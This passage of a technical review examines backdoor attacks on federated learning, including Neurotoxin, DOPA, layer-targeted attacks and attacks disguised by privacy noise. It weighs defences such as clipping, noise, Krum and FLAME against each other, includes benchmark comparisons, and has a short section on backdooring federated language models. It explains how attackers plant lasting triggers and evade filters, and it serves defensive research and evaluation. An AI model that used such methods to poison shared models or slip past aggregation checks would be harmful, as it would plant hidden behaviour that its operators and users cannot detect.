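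The paper's results for noise are more mixed than its claim that the attack withstands it. In a separate test with several noise levels, noise did stop the backdoor, but it also lowered clean accuracy. As the noise grew, accuracy fell more on correctly labelled Southwest aeroplanes than on ordinary ones. Models learn rare inputs less well, so noise reduces accuracy most on the inputs that are most exposed to the attack.

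Filtering had a similar drawback. When ten honest clients also had Southwest photographs, Krum never selected an update from any of them. In another test, one honest client among 90 had 588 correctly labelled photographs of aeroplanes from another airline, WOW. Krum excluded both the attacker and this client, and the model did poorly on WOW aeroplanes.

### What the theory of edge-case backdoors proves

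Wang and colleagues also argue that backdoors are hard to rule out in principle. Their main theorem starts from adversarial examples, inputs that a small, carefully chosen change causes a model to misclassify. Suppose such a change, of size at most *a*, exists for each of *m* rare inputs. Then one can alter the weights of a single layer so that the model misclassifies the unchanged rare inputs and treats all the other examples exactly as before. The alteration $\Delta_W$ need be no larger than

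$$\lVert \Delta_W\rVert \;\le\; \frac{a\sqrt{m}}{\kappa}$$

where *κ* is the smallest singular value of the matrix of the layer's inputs, one row per example. It is close to zero when the layer can hardly tell some examples apart. The proof looks for a change of weights that leaves the layer's output the same for ordinary examples. For each rare input, the change must instead produce the output that the adversarial version would have caused. The later layers then do the rest.

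The theorem limits a slightly different norm, but the same steps give the same upper limit for the L2 norm that clipping uses. If *a* = 0.5, *m* = 100 and *κ* = 2, an alteration of norm 2.5 is enough. With a clipping bound of 2 and ten clients per round, a malicious client that takes part in every round could make that alteration in 13 rounds, provided honest clients' updates did not reverse any of the change. The theorem also gives a lower limit, which rises as the rare inputs more closely resemble ordinary ones within the layer, so unusual inputs are easier to attack.

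Wang and colleagues conclude from this that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples, which remains an unsolved problem. This conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. The calculation requires the layer to have at least as many inputs as there are examples, or 50,000 for CIFAR-10's training images. It also proves only that backdoored weights exist nearby, not that a few malicious clients can make the server adopt them. The voting certificates of Cao and colleagues limit who can influence the weights, so they hold no matter how many backdoored models exist.

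Two further results concern detection. The first is that checking whether a network agrees with a given labelling rule on every possible input is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in all cases. This worst-case result doesn't rule out a method that finds most backdoors, which would still be useful to a defender. The second is a construction of two networks that differ only in a tiny region of the input space, which a gradient-guided search will almost certainly miss. The proof sketch defines this region as the inputs whose average value exceeds one half, but that includes half of all random inputs. Raising the threshold to three quarters fixes the argument, because a random input with 784 values then falls in the region with a probability below 10⁻⁴².

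Anyone who tested the model on a picture of a Southwest aeroplane would find the backdoor immediately, so it is not hidden in that way. The difficulty is knowing which pictures to test.

Defenders can respond in several ways, but each has a drawback. A tighter clipping bound slows the attack but also limits updates from honest clients with rare data. A smaller network is harder to backdoor, as Wang and colleagues found, but less accurate. The attack also weakened as honest clients received more of the rare examples with correct labels, but it remained fairly strong when those clients held half of the examples.

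The share of clients the attacker is assumed to control is also open to question. If clients are sampled at random, one malicious update in every hundred corresponds to controlling 1% of them, or 100,000 phones in a population of ten million. Wang and colleagues found that less frequent attacks still succeeded if training went on long enough, but even the lowest frequency they tried, one attack per hundred rounds, would correspond to 10,000 phones.

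### Weights that honest clients leave alone

Clipping restricts how a backdoor gets into the model, and defenders have often relied on later honest training to remove it. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack designed to make backdoors last. Most of the length of an honest update comes from a small number of weights. The attack avoids these weights and puts the backdoor in ones that honest clients seldom change, so later honest updates are less likely to overwrite it.

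They measured a backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds after the last malicious update before the success rate falls below 50%. In every test the server clipped updates, using the smallest bound that did not slow honest training. One malicious client took part in each round of the attack. For word prediction on Reddit comments, the lifespans were as follows:

| Setting | Rounds with an attacker | Ordinary backdoor | Neurotoxin |
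|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping, 10 clients per round | 40 | 17 | 70 |
| Clipping and a noise level of 0.001, 10 clients per round | 40 | 13 | 41 |
| Clipping, 100 clients per round | 150 | 56 | 154 |
| Clipping, trigger of a single common word | 80 | 32 | 122 |

Neurotoxin's advantage is clearest with the single-word trigger. Honest clients often use common words, so their updates keep changing the weights that represent those words. These changes erased the ordinary backdoor in fewer rounds than it had taken to plant. With Neurotoxin, the backdoor survived after the attack ended for one and a half times as many rounds as the attack had lasted.

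Noise shortened Neurotoxin's lifespan by about 40% and the ordinary backdoor's by a quarter. Zhang and colleagues explain that honest updates already disturb an ordinary backdoor, so a little noise adds only slightly to the disturbance. Honest updates barely change the weights Neurotoxin uses, so the same noise increases the disturbance there by a much larger proportion. This supports the conjecture that small noise works by disturbing the weights a backdoor needs. But Neurotoxin still lasted three times as long as the ordinary backdoor under noise.

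Zhang and colleagues designed Neurotoxin to survive honest training with clipping always in place. They also tested it against noise, but did not design it for that. In another test, the server applied only the largest entries of the combined update. This should have removed exactly the changes that Neurotoxin makes, but it only weakened the attack. A detector that looks for updates it cannot reconstruct well also failed to keep the backdoor out, and it would not work under secure aggregation.

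The Reddit model trained for up to 2,200 rounds, so a backdoor lifespan of 70 rounds is short. A server could therefore train the model for several hundred more rounds before releasing it, ideally with devices it trusts. This fails if malicious clients keep taking part until the end, and an operator cannot know when they have stopped. In a large federation, the stronger objection to the attack is the access it requires, because the attacker needed to take part in 40 or more rounds.

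### Triggers fitted to the model

Bagdasaryan and colleagues chose the pattern for their pixel-pattern backdoors in advance, and the model had to learn to respond to it. An attacker can also adjust the pattern to suit the model. If the model already partly responds to a pattern, a much smaller change to its weights is enough to create the backdoor. F3BA, the attack that Fang and Chen ran against CRFL, worked partly in this way.

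Two attacks from 2023, A3FL and IBA, developed the idea. A3FL keeps adapting the trigger so that it withstands the changes honest training makes to the model. IBA learns a trigger that people can hardly see and, much like Neurotoxin, puts the backdoor into weights that the main task rarely changes.

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DOPA*, reduced the attacker's means to a single client that knows nothing about the defence. A trigger fitted to one version of the global model may stop working once honest clients have trained further. DOPA therefore looks for a trigger that works on several differently trained versions of the model at once. In their tests, ten of 100 clients took part in each round. The attack lasted 50 rounds, so the server selected the malicious client about five times. The table gives the average attack success rate over the ten rounds after that, with the number of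 malicious clients in brackets:

| Defence | Neurotoxin (10), CIFAR-10 | A3FL (1), CIFAR-10 | A3FL (5), CIFAR-10 | DOPA (1), CIFAR-10 | DOPA (1), TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% | 78.0% |
| Clipping bound 1.0 | 3.4% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% | 90.5% |
| Clipping bound 0.1 | 0.5% | 23.7% | 79.4% | 90.6% | – |
| Clipping bound 1.0, noise level 0.0015 | 1.7% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% | 91.3% |
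| FLAME | 0.5% | 8.1% | 17.9% | 99.1% | 1.7% |
| Krum | 0.6% | 11.2% | 7.9% | 42.8% | 0.9% |

With a bound of 0.1 and equal weights, one client can move the model by 0.01 each time it takes part, or 0.05 over five rounds. A success rate above 90% is surprising after so small a change, but on CIFAR-10 part of the explanation is that the trigger can work without any malicious updates. When Qin and colleagues applied a DOPA trigger to a model that had never received one, the model assigned 50.4% of the marked images to the target class. In some runs, the success rate still reached 40% to 50% even though Krum rejected every malicious update.

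About half of DOPA's success on CIFAR-10 may thus come from an adversarial example, a pattern that also misleads a clean model. Even a clipping bound of zero could not prevent that. Such a pattern also weakens the guarantees. If clean models already assign half of the marked images to the target class, the limit from Xie and colleagues at ε = 0.63 allows a single malicious client to raise the success rate to 95%. On TinyImageNet, a harder task, the success rates under FLAME and Krum were close to zero, so the 90% success rate under clipping must come almost entirely from poisoned training.

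The experiment has other limitations. All runs used the same random seed, and the attack did better on TinyImageNet with clipping than with no defence, which suggests that chance had a considerable effect. The noise was extremely weak. With ten clients and a clipping bound of 1, a noise level of 0.0015 corresponds to a noise multiplier of 0.015, and the largest malicious change to the model in one round was 67 times the noise in the same direction. The test shows that this setting is useless against DOPA, but it doesn't show how much noise would be enough.

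FLAME's failure on CIFAR-10 is stronger evidence of a weakness, because DOPA was not designed to defeat FLAME. Neurotoxin also did poorly in the same table, but a competing team ran those tests and the attack was short. The results are consistent with Zhang and colleagues' own finding that their Neurotoxin backdoor takes many rounds to plant.

The tighter bound helped against A3FL, reducing a single client's success rate from 99% to 24%. Against DOPA, defenders need other signals, such as checks on the inputs, or training that makes the model less sensitive to small patterns, as in FLIP. Defenders can also question whether the attacker could alter inputs when the model is in use, since somebody has to put the trigger on the image, and Qin and colleagues concede that such a pattern is unlikely to appear by itself. An attacker who can alter inputs may be able to mislead the model without poisoning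 it.

### Changes confined to a few layers

FLAME compares whole updates, but a backdoor may depend on only a few layers of a network. *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues, February 2026) describes an attack that takes advantage of this. The malicious clients find out which layers carry the backdoor, change those and keep the other layers like those of an honest model. The update then looks ordinary when measured over all the weights.

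In the tests, ten of 100 clients were malicious and ten clients took part in each round. Under FLAME, the backdoor succeeded 97% of the time with ResNet-18 and 93% with VGG-19, both trained on CIFAR-10, and 66% with a small network trained on pictures of clothing. Ordinary data poisoning succeeded at most 8% of the time under FLAME. These figures come from the best runs, so a typical run may have done worse. A layer-targeted attack from 2023 had reached 82%, 93% and 66% on the same three models, so the new attack clearly improved on it only for ResNet-18.

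The filter's admission rates explain the result. For ResNet-18, FLAME admitted 89.5% of the malicious updates and only 58.6% of the honest ones. The malicious clients share information and use an average of their own honest models for the layers they leave unaltered. An average lies nearer the centre of the group than most single updates, so the malicious update looks more typical than an honest update from unusual data. If 10% of the updates were malicious before filtering, these rates would raise their share to about 14.5%.

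Nguyen and colleagues assumed that FLAME's clipping and noise would deal with whatever the filter missed, and this attack is a counterexample. However, Foroughi and colleagues tuned the attack to FLAME, choosing its main settings by trying them against that defence with ResNet-18. They used the same settings in all their tests, including those against Multi-Krum and FLTrust, where the attack reached 92% and 96% with ResNet-18.

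They did not test plain clipping with noise, which has no filter to evade. They recommend judging each layer separately. A server could also clip each layer separately, but nobody has yet shown that this stops the attack, and an attacker who knew the layer bounds could spread the backdoor over more layers. The attack also assumes that a tenth of all clients cooperate and control their own training, which is plausible for a small federation but not for one that trains a phone keyboard.

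### Privacy noise as cover

When clients add noise to their own updates for privacy, honest updates become long and erratic. *Towards the Robustness of Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Qi, Wang and Huang, 2024) shows how an attacker can exploit this. A malicious client leaves out the noise and scales up its poisoned update to match the length of the noisy honest ones, so it can no longer be detected by its length. The honest clients' noise largely cancels in the average, while the full length of the poisoned update points in the attacker's direction.

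In ResNet-18, noise of only a hundredth of the clipping bound on each weight adds up to a total norm 33 times the bound. A malicious client can therefore send an update 33 times as long as clipping was meant to allow and still look normal. An update that large would cancel the effect of averaging in a round of 30 clients.

Qi and colleagues used 100 clients, 15% of them malicious, and trained ResNet-18 on three sets of images. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then clean accuracy:

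| Dataset | No noise, existing attack | Noisy updates, existing attack | Noisy updates, simpler variant of the new attack | Noisy updates, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.8%, 98.9% | 14.5%, 97.8% | 17.1%, 97.9% | 99.8%, 91.5% |
| FEMNIST | 100%, 84.5% | 3.1%, 78.1% | 2.4%, 78.3% | 98.2%, 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.4%, 68.4% | 16.8%, 45.1% | 53.6%, 47.5% | 100%, 10.0% |

Noise worked well against the existing attack but reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 23 points. The new attack, which Qi and colleagues designed for this kind of private training, restored the success rate on all three datasets. But on CIFAR-10 the model's accuracy fell to 10%, which is what a ten-class model scores if it assigns every image to the target class, whether or not it contains the trigger. Any operator would notice this. On FEMNIST, accuracy fell to 50%, which would also attract attention. Only the MNIST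 result resembles a hidden backdoor, and even there accuracy fell by six points. The simpler variant on CIFAR-10 is in some ways more worrying, since it succeeded on more than half of the images without reducing accuracy any further.

Filters offer little help when honest clients' updates are noisy, because they look for outliers and the malicious updates may be more regular than the honest ones. Qi and colleagues warn that a filter can then remove mostly honest updates and leave the model worse protected. *DP-Poison* (2024) describes a further disguise, in which the attacker chooses the noise so that it carries the attack while looking like privacy protection.

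Qi and colleagues propose a defence that uses another signal, the average of all the entries in an update. Random noise averages out to almost nothing over millions of entries, while a lengthened malicious update tends to leave a larger average. In their measurements, this average separated the two kinds of update well. But it is a single number that the sender controls, so it may not work against an attacker who knows about it.

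If clients trust the server, a simpler defence is to let it add the noise, as in DP-FedAvg. The server then receives updates without noise and can clip them to the bound, so attackers can no longer use noise to disguise a malicious update. Where clients must add noise themselves, a proof such as RoFL's would have to show that the update was within the bound before the noise was added, and that the noise was really random.

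### Colluding clients that divide a change

Several malicious clients can share a change among themselves so that no single update stands out. Clipping still limits the size of each client's update, but the attack takes less time in proportion to the number of clients. If one client needs 30 rounds to reach a backdoored model, three clients need ten. In Qin and colleagues' tests with a bound of 0.1, using five malicious clients instead of one raised A3FL's success rate from 24% to 79%.

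Attackers can also divide the trigger into fragments, one for each client, and Foroughi and colleagues tested this distributed attack. With the small network, it succeeded 99.9% of the time under plain averaging but only 0.4% under FLAME, where it was no better in practice than an undivided trigger. Under FLTrust, the divided trigger succeeded every time, compared with 69% for the undivided one. With ResNet-18, the distributed attack reached only 11% without any defence, so its 4% under FLAME is weak evidence that FLAME stopped it. None of these tests adapted the attack to the defence. Dividing the trigger makes each update less conspicuous, but it does not by itself make an update resemble an honest one, which the layer-targeted attack achieves by sharing information.

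Attackers who cooperate may be easier to detect, because clients that pursue the same goal tend to send similar updates. The defence FoolsGold gives less weight to updates that point in very similar directions. It did not help against ten clients running Neurotoxin in Qin and colleagues' tests, where the attack's success rate was 65% with FoolsGold and 64% without it. When there is only one attacker, as in DOPA, FoolsGold has no second malicious update to compare with the first.

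Wang and colleagues tested only attackers who acted independently, and expected collusion to make their attack stronger. How much attackers could gain by coordinating against a defence without a certificate is therefore still largely unmeasured. The certificates based on differential privacy and voting already assume that the malicious clients coordinate perfectly, so collusion doesn't help an attacker against them unless it brings in more clients than the certificate covers.

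## How well do the defences hold when tested side by side?

FLAME did well against every attack its developers tried, yet the layer-targeted attack of Foroughi and colleagues succeeded against it 97% of the time. Like most papers on defences and attacks, the two used different models, attackers and settings, so their figures are hard to compare. Three recent studies tested several defences against the same attackers. In all three, clipping often failed against attackers who kept taking part in training, but their results for filters differed.

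### Four defences, one group of attackers

Lian and colleagues divided each set of images unevenly among 100 clients, four of them malicious, and the server sampled ten clients per round. The malicious clients added a pattern of four short bars to the top-left corner of some training images and labelled them as the target class. They did not boost their updates. The attack began once the model had learned its task and lasted 200 rounds. Nearly two thirds of those rounds included no malicious clients, and the server received about 80 malicious updates in total.

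Without a defence, the backdoor succeeded 92% of the time on MNIST, 94% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 87% on CIFAR-10. The table gives the attack success rate, then clean accuracy, at the end of the attack. Each figure is an average over five runs with different random seeds:

| Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping and noise | 0.4%, 99.1% | 66.2%, 89.0% | 71.5%, 86.6% |
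| Multi-Krum | 0.2%, 99.0% | 1.4%, 88.4% | 9.4%, 84.5% |
| FLTrust | 0.2%, 98.5% | 2.7%, 87.6% | 20.6%, 86.5% |
| FLAME | 0.1%, 99.0% | 1.7%, 87.3% | 27.7%, 81.5% |

To test clipping with noise, Lian and colleagues set the clipping bound to the median norm of honest updates in a clean run and chose noise that lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. This rule gave very different amounts of protection on the three datasets. If they added the noise to the average of the ten updates, the largest shift one malicious client could cause in a round was 3.7 times the noise in that direction on MNIST, 8.5 times on Fashion-MNIST and about 960 times on CIFAR-10. The attack success rates rise in the same order. The networks and images also differ, so the noise may not be the only reason, but the relative noise on CIFAR-10 was so small that the result is close to a test of clipping alone.

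More noise would have reduced accuracy substantially. In clean runs on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 0.8 points at a noise level of 0.0005 and by 2.1 points at 0.001. At 0.005, a level that was acceptable for the digit model, it fell by 16 points.

The filters did much better than clipping and noise, although FLAME was five points less accurate on CIFAR-10. On that dataset, Multi-Krum admitted 5% of the malicious updates, FLAME 22% and FLTrust 64%. About 17 malicious updates got past FLAME over 200 rounds, which was enough for the attack to reach a success rate of 28%.

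These attackers did nothing to get past the filters. On CIFAR-10 they trained for six passes over their data while honest clients trained for two, which probably made their updates easier to spot. An attacker who knew about Multi-Krum could have trained for fewer passes.

Such results depend heavily on details, as a software error showed. ResNet-18, the model used for CIFAR-10, keeps batch-normalisation statistics, which are running averages of its internal signals. The first version of the code passed these through the defences along with the weights. Every CIFAR-10 run with FLAME then broke down within eight rounds, and FLTrust admitted about 26% of malicious updates instead of about 60%. Lian and colleagues corrected the error and repeated the runs.

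### What the split-trigger attack really tests

Many papers test their defence against the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which Xie, Huang and colleagues introduced in 2020. Each malicious client trains on one piece of the trigger, and the attacker later puts the whole trigger on the input. DBA had a reputation for being stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect than an attack with an undivided trigger. But the original comparison used four malicious clients for DBA and only one for the undivided trigger.

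Lian and colleagues separated the effect of splitting the trigger from the effect of using more attackers by also testing four clients that each use the whole trigger. They used a version of DBA's own setting, where each attacker sends one boosted update, and measured the backdoor's success rate after 100 further rounds of honest training. The split attack's success rate was 8.5 percentage points higher than the single attacker's, which agrees with the original claim. With four attackers using the whole trigger, the rate was 22.8 points higher than the single attacker's. Most of DBA's advantage therefore came from the extra attackers, and splitting the trigger reduced it.

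Splitting the trigger helped when the pieces were far apart. With one bar in each corner of the image, the split trigger on ResNet-18 was 16.6 points ahead of the whole trigger after 100 rounds with only honest clients. DBA places its pieces close together, and Lian and colleagues tested the four defences only against that closer layout.

A defence that does well against DBA's split trigger may still fail against the whole trigger. On Fashion-MNIST, clipping and noise held the split trigger to 2.2%, while the same four clients with the whole trigger reached 66.2%. Testing only DBA would have suggested almost complete protection. Much of the difference arises because the split trigger was weaker to begin with, reaching only 41% on Fashion-MNIST with no defence. On CIFAR-10, the split trigger also did worse than the whole one under all four defences, and the filters admitted its updates no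 more often than the whole trigger's.

Lian and colleagues examined fifteen published papers that used DBA as a test or a baseline. Four do not report how many clients ran the attack. One of these is the FLAME paper, so the 3.2% attack success rate it reports for DBA is hard to interpret. None of the fifteen checked whether a single piece of the trigger still worked. Models trained on pieces do not learn one combined trigger. Their best single piece was typically 86% as successful as the whole trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. A defence could therefore remove the response to the whole trigger and leave a piece active, though this did not happen with the repair methods that Lian and colleagues tried.

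### BackFed

The BackFed benchmark has stronger attackers. Dao and colleagues made 10% of clients malicious and sampled clients at random, which on CIFAR-10 puts an average of one malicious client in each round of ten. The attack lasted 300 rounds, so the server received nearly four times as many malicious updates as in the experiment by Lian and colleagues. The attackers did not know the server's aggregation rule. The table shows the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 over the last 30 rounds of the attack:

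| Defence | Fixed pattern | Split trigger | Rare inputs | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 37.8% | 46.6% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Clipping | 48.9% | 9.5% | 46.8% | 90.0% | 100% |
| FLAME | 84.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2% | 3.4% | 35.4% | 60.5% | 100% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 1.8% | 32.5% | 31.9% | 100% |

Clipping made little difference except against the split trigger. On handwritten characters from 3,550 writers, it made no difference. The fixed pattern succeeded 67% of the time with clipping and 65% without a defence. Clipping was designed to stop attacks that boost malicious updates, and when all malicious clients did this in a single round, it reduced the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99% to zero. Krum did badly in that test, with the attack succeeding 76% of the time, because the boosted updates lay close to one another. BackFed reports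 no results for clipping with noise, so it does not show whether noise would have helped against the persistent attackers.

The IBA column needs correcting because, as with DOPA, part of the attack's success does not come from poisoning. The trigger already succeeded on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before any malicious client had sent an update. Multi-Krum had an unrealistic advantage because Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious updates in each round.

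FLAME did worse than no defence. Against the fixed pattern, it caught 11.5% of the malicious updates, and only 4.1% of the updates it rejected were malicious. In rounds with at least one malicious client, about 15% of the updates are malicious on average. At these detection rates, FLAME would reject nearly half of the honest updates and raise the malicious share of the remaining updates to about 23%.

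This contradicts Lian and colleagues' experiment, in which FLAME rejected 78% of malicious updates on the same images with the same type of network. The difference may be due to the number of attackers and how long they trained, but it may also be due to the software. Dao and colleagues warn that FLAME's grouping algorithm is sensitive to its settings, and the batch-normalisation error shows how easily a filter can go wrong on ResNet-18. FLAME caught 69% of the malicious updates on the handwritten characters, where BackFed uses a simpler network that normally has no batch-normalisation statistics. This is consistent with a software problem but doesn't prove there was one.

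Dao and colleagues also found errors in other published code. A3FL's code allowed pixel values that no real image can have, and the attack became much weaker when they fixed this. Neurotoxin's code used the same poisoned data for training and testing. They also found that Neurotoxin was less effective when the malicious clients had separate datasets instead of sharing one, because each client then chose different weights to hide the backdoor in, and honest training could erase it more easily.

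### BackDFL: training without a server

Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026), in *BackDFL*, compared thirteen defences in networks without a server, where each client averages its neighbours' models itself, as in the work of Syros and colleagues. They used 20 clients with ten neighbours each. Three clients (15%) were malicious, and every client took part in every round. The attack lasted 30 rounds. The table shows results for four of the defences when clients held different mixes of classes. The success rate is that of the worst-affected honest client:

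| Defence | Neurotoxin, photographs | A3FL, photographs | IBA, photographs | Neurotoxin, traffic signs | A3FL, traffic signs | IBA, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 26% | 39% | 84% | 29% | 53% | 75% |
| Clipping and noise | 27% | 41% | 87% | 53% | 61% | 80% |
| FLAME | 24% | 44% | 88% | 6% | 36% | 68% |
| Multi-Krum | 21% | 78% | 79% | 77% | 85% | 84% |

Adding noise to clipping never helped in these six tests, and against Neurotoxin on traffic signs the backdoor was much more successful with noise than without it. The paper gives the clipping bounds and noise levels only in its code repository, so the noise may simply have been too weak to matter. The comparison also reports no results without a defence, so readers cannot tell how much the defences weakened each attack.

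FLAME had the lowest average attack success rate of the thirteen defences, at 34%, slightly below that of a filter that Bouchiha and colleagues propose themselves. Their version of ResNet-18 has no batch-normalisation statistics, so the problem Lian and colleagues encountered could not arise. Multi-Krum, which mostly did better than FLAME on CIFAR-10 in the other two studies, was among the defences that weakened most when clients' data differed.

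A separate experiment tested defences against the Neurotoxin attack, with and without a server, on the task of recognising activities from phone sensors. With a server, FLAME and Multi-Krum held the attack's success rate to around 20%, while clipping, with or without noise, left a persistent backdoor. Without a server, clipping with noise failed almost completely, and even FLAME and Multi-Krum let some of the attack through. Bouchiha and colleagues explain that each client sees too few updates to recognise an unusual one, and that its own model, which it uses for comparison, gradually becomes poisoned too.

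The network layout contributes to this. Each client has ten neighbours chosen at random from the other 19, so an honest client has a one in eight chance of having all three malicious clients among them. For about two of the 17 honest clients, 30% of neighbours would be malicious, compared with 15% of clients in the whole network. The benchmark reports the worst-affected client, so its figures reflect these clients more than the average one.

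### Language models

The evidence for language models is much thinner. Dao and colleagues attacked a next-word predictor and ALBERT, a small pretrained language model fine-tuned to judge the mood of tweets. Malicious clients, again 10% of the total, boosted their updates for 200 rounds. The backdoors succeeded more than 95% of the time, and still did after 200 rounds of honest training. These runs had no defence, though clipping would be the obvious one to try because the attack relied on boosting.

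Zhang and colleagues clipped updates in all ten of their tasks, one of which trained GPT-2, a language model with 120 million weights, on Reddit comments. They report that Neurotoxin's backdoors outlasted ordinary ones in every setting. The 2026 work on federated instruction tuning, which trains a language model to follow instructions, tested filters against thinly spread poisoned data, but its attackers did not manipulate their updates. Federated fine-tuning now often trains only a small set of added weights. This changes the typical norms of the updates and the noise, so clipping bounds and noise levels chosen for older word predictors are unlikely to suit it.

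### How many attackers are realistic?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that large production systems contain very few malicious clients, and that simple defences such as clipping are then enough. Zhang and colleagues agree that malicious clients are rare and assume that the attacker controls fewer than 1% of devices. They also cite the claim about clipping as a reason to treat it as a strong defence, but present an attack that gets past it.

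Their attacker is stronger than the percentage suggests. In the word-prediction task, it sends 40 of up to 22,000 updates, or about 0.2%. But it sends one in each of 40 rounds, and each round has only ten clients, so 10% of the updates are malicious while the attack lasts. If the server sampled clients at random, the attacker would need to control 800 of the 8,000 devices to send one malicious update per round on average. With 0.2% of the devices, it would send one about every 50 rounds, and honest training would have time to undo much of its effect before the next one arrived.

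The same calculation makes the other experiments comparable. The last column shows how many phones an attacker would need for the same share of updates in a population of ten million:

| Experiment | Malicious updates per round | Share of a round | Malicious updates in total | Phones needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues | 0.4 of 10 | 4% | 80 | 400,000 |
| Dao and colleagues, photographs | 1 of 10 | 10% | 300 | 1,000,000 |
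| Bouchiha and colleagues | 3 of 20 | 15% | 90 | 1,500,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues, word prediction | 1 of 10 | 10% | 40 | 1,000,000 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues are right that none of these attacks is plausible against a phone keyboard unless the attacker can influence which devices the server selects. The benchmarks more closely resemble a small consortium of hospitals or banks, so the failures of clipping in them do not show that it would fail at Google's scale.

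Their claim that clipping is enough rests on untargeted attacks, which every honest client's data contradict. A backdoor with a rare trigger meets far less resistance, so fewer attackers may be enough. These four experiments don't show how few would be enough under random sampling, in a population of realistic size and with clipping in place.

### What a fair test has to fix

A test has to fix both how many malicious updates reach the server in a round and when they arrive. In BackFed, the split trigger was weaker than the fixed one under random sampling but became stronger and longer-lasting when Dao and colleagues put all the attackers into the same rounds. Eight of the fifteen papers Lian and colleagues examined do not specify whether attackers were sampled or forced to take part.

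A fair comparison also requires tuning each attack and defence separately. Lian and colleagues first chose the length of the attackers' training to suit the whole trigger, and on small networks the split trigger then trailed by up to 56 points. When they chose the best length for each attack, the split trigger matched the whole trigger or did slightly better. For defences, one way is to tune each until it lowers clean accuracy by one point and then compare the attack success rates. Lian and colleagues did this for clipping and noise but left FLAME's noise at its usual setting, where accuracy was several points lower.

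A low attack success rate is useful only if the model still works. BackFed tested Robust Learning Rate, a defence that reverses the server's step for weights on which too few clients agree. It kept the fixed pattern's success rate to 0.2% on handwritten characters, but training with it from the start gave a clean accuracy of 28%, compared with 75% for plain averaging and 73% with clipping.

Results for the same defence show why measurement should continue after the attack stops. On CIFAR-10, the fixed pattern's success rate against it averaged only 11% over the last 30 rounds of the attack. Yet the backdoor later spent 97 rounds above 50%, so it must have recovered during honest training. Dao and colleagues found that a low server learning rate slows the attack but also makes the backdoor last longer, because honest updates correct the model more slowly. Lian and colleagues followed their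 undefended models for 100 honest rounds but measured the defended ones only at the end of the attack.

If the attacker fits the trigger to the model, a test also needs to report the trigger's success rate on an unpoisoned model. Without that figure, a reader cannot tell whether the defence failed to keep a backdoor out or the trigger would have worked almost as well without one.

None of the three comparisons meets the most demanding requirement, which is to test each defence against an attack designed for it. Bouchiha and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the aggregation rule, but they run the same published attacks against all thirteen defences. A3FL and IBA adapt their triggers to the model, which is different from adapting their updates to a clipping bound or a filter. A fair comparison would test clipping against a norm-bounded attack and FLAME against a layer-targeted one, with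 equal effort spent tuning each attack. That would take many more runs than the 875 Lian and colleagues needed for attackers who ignored the defence.
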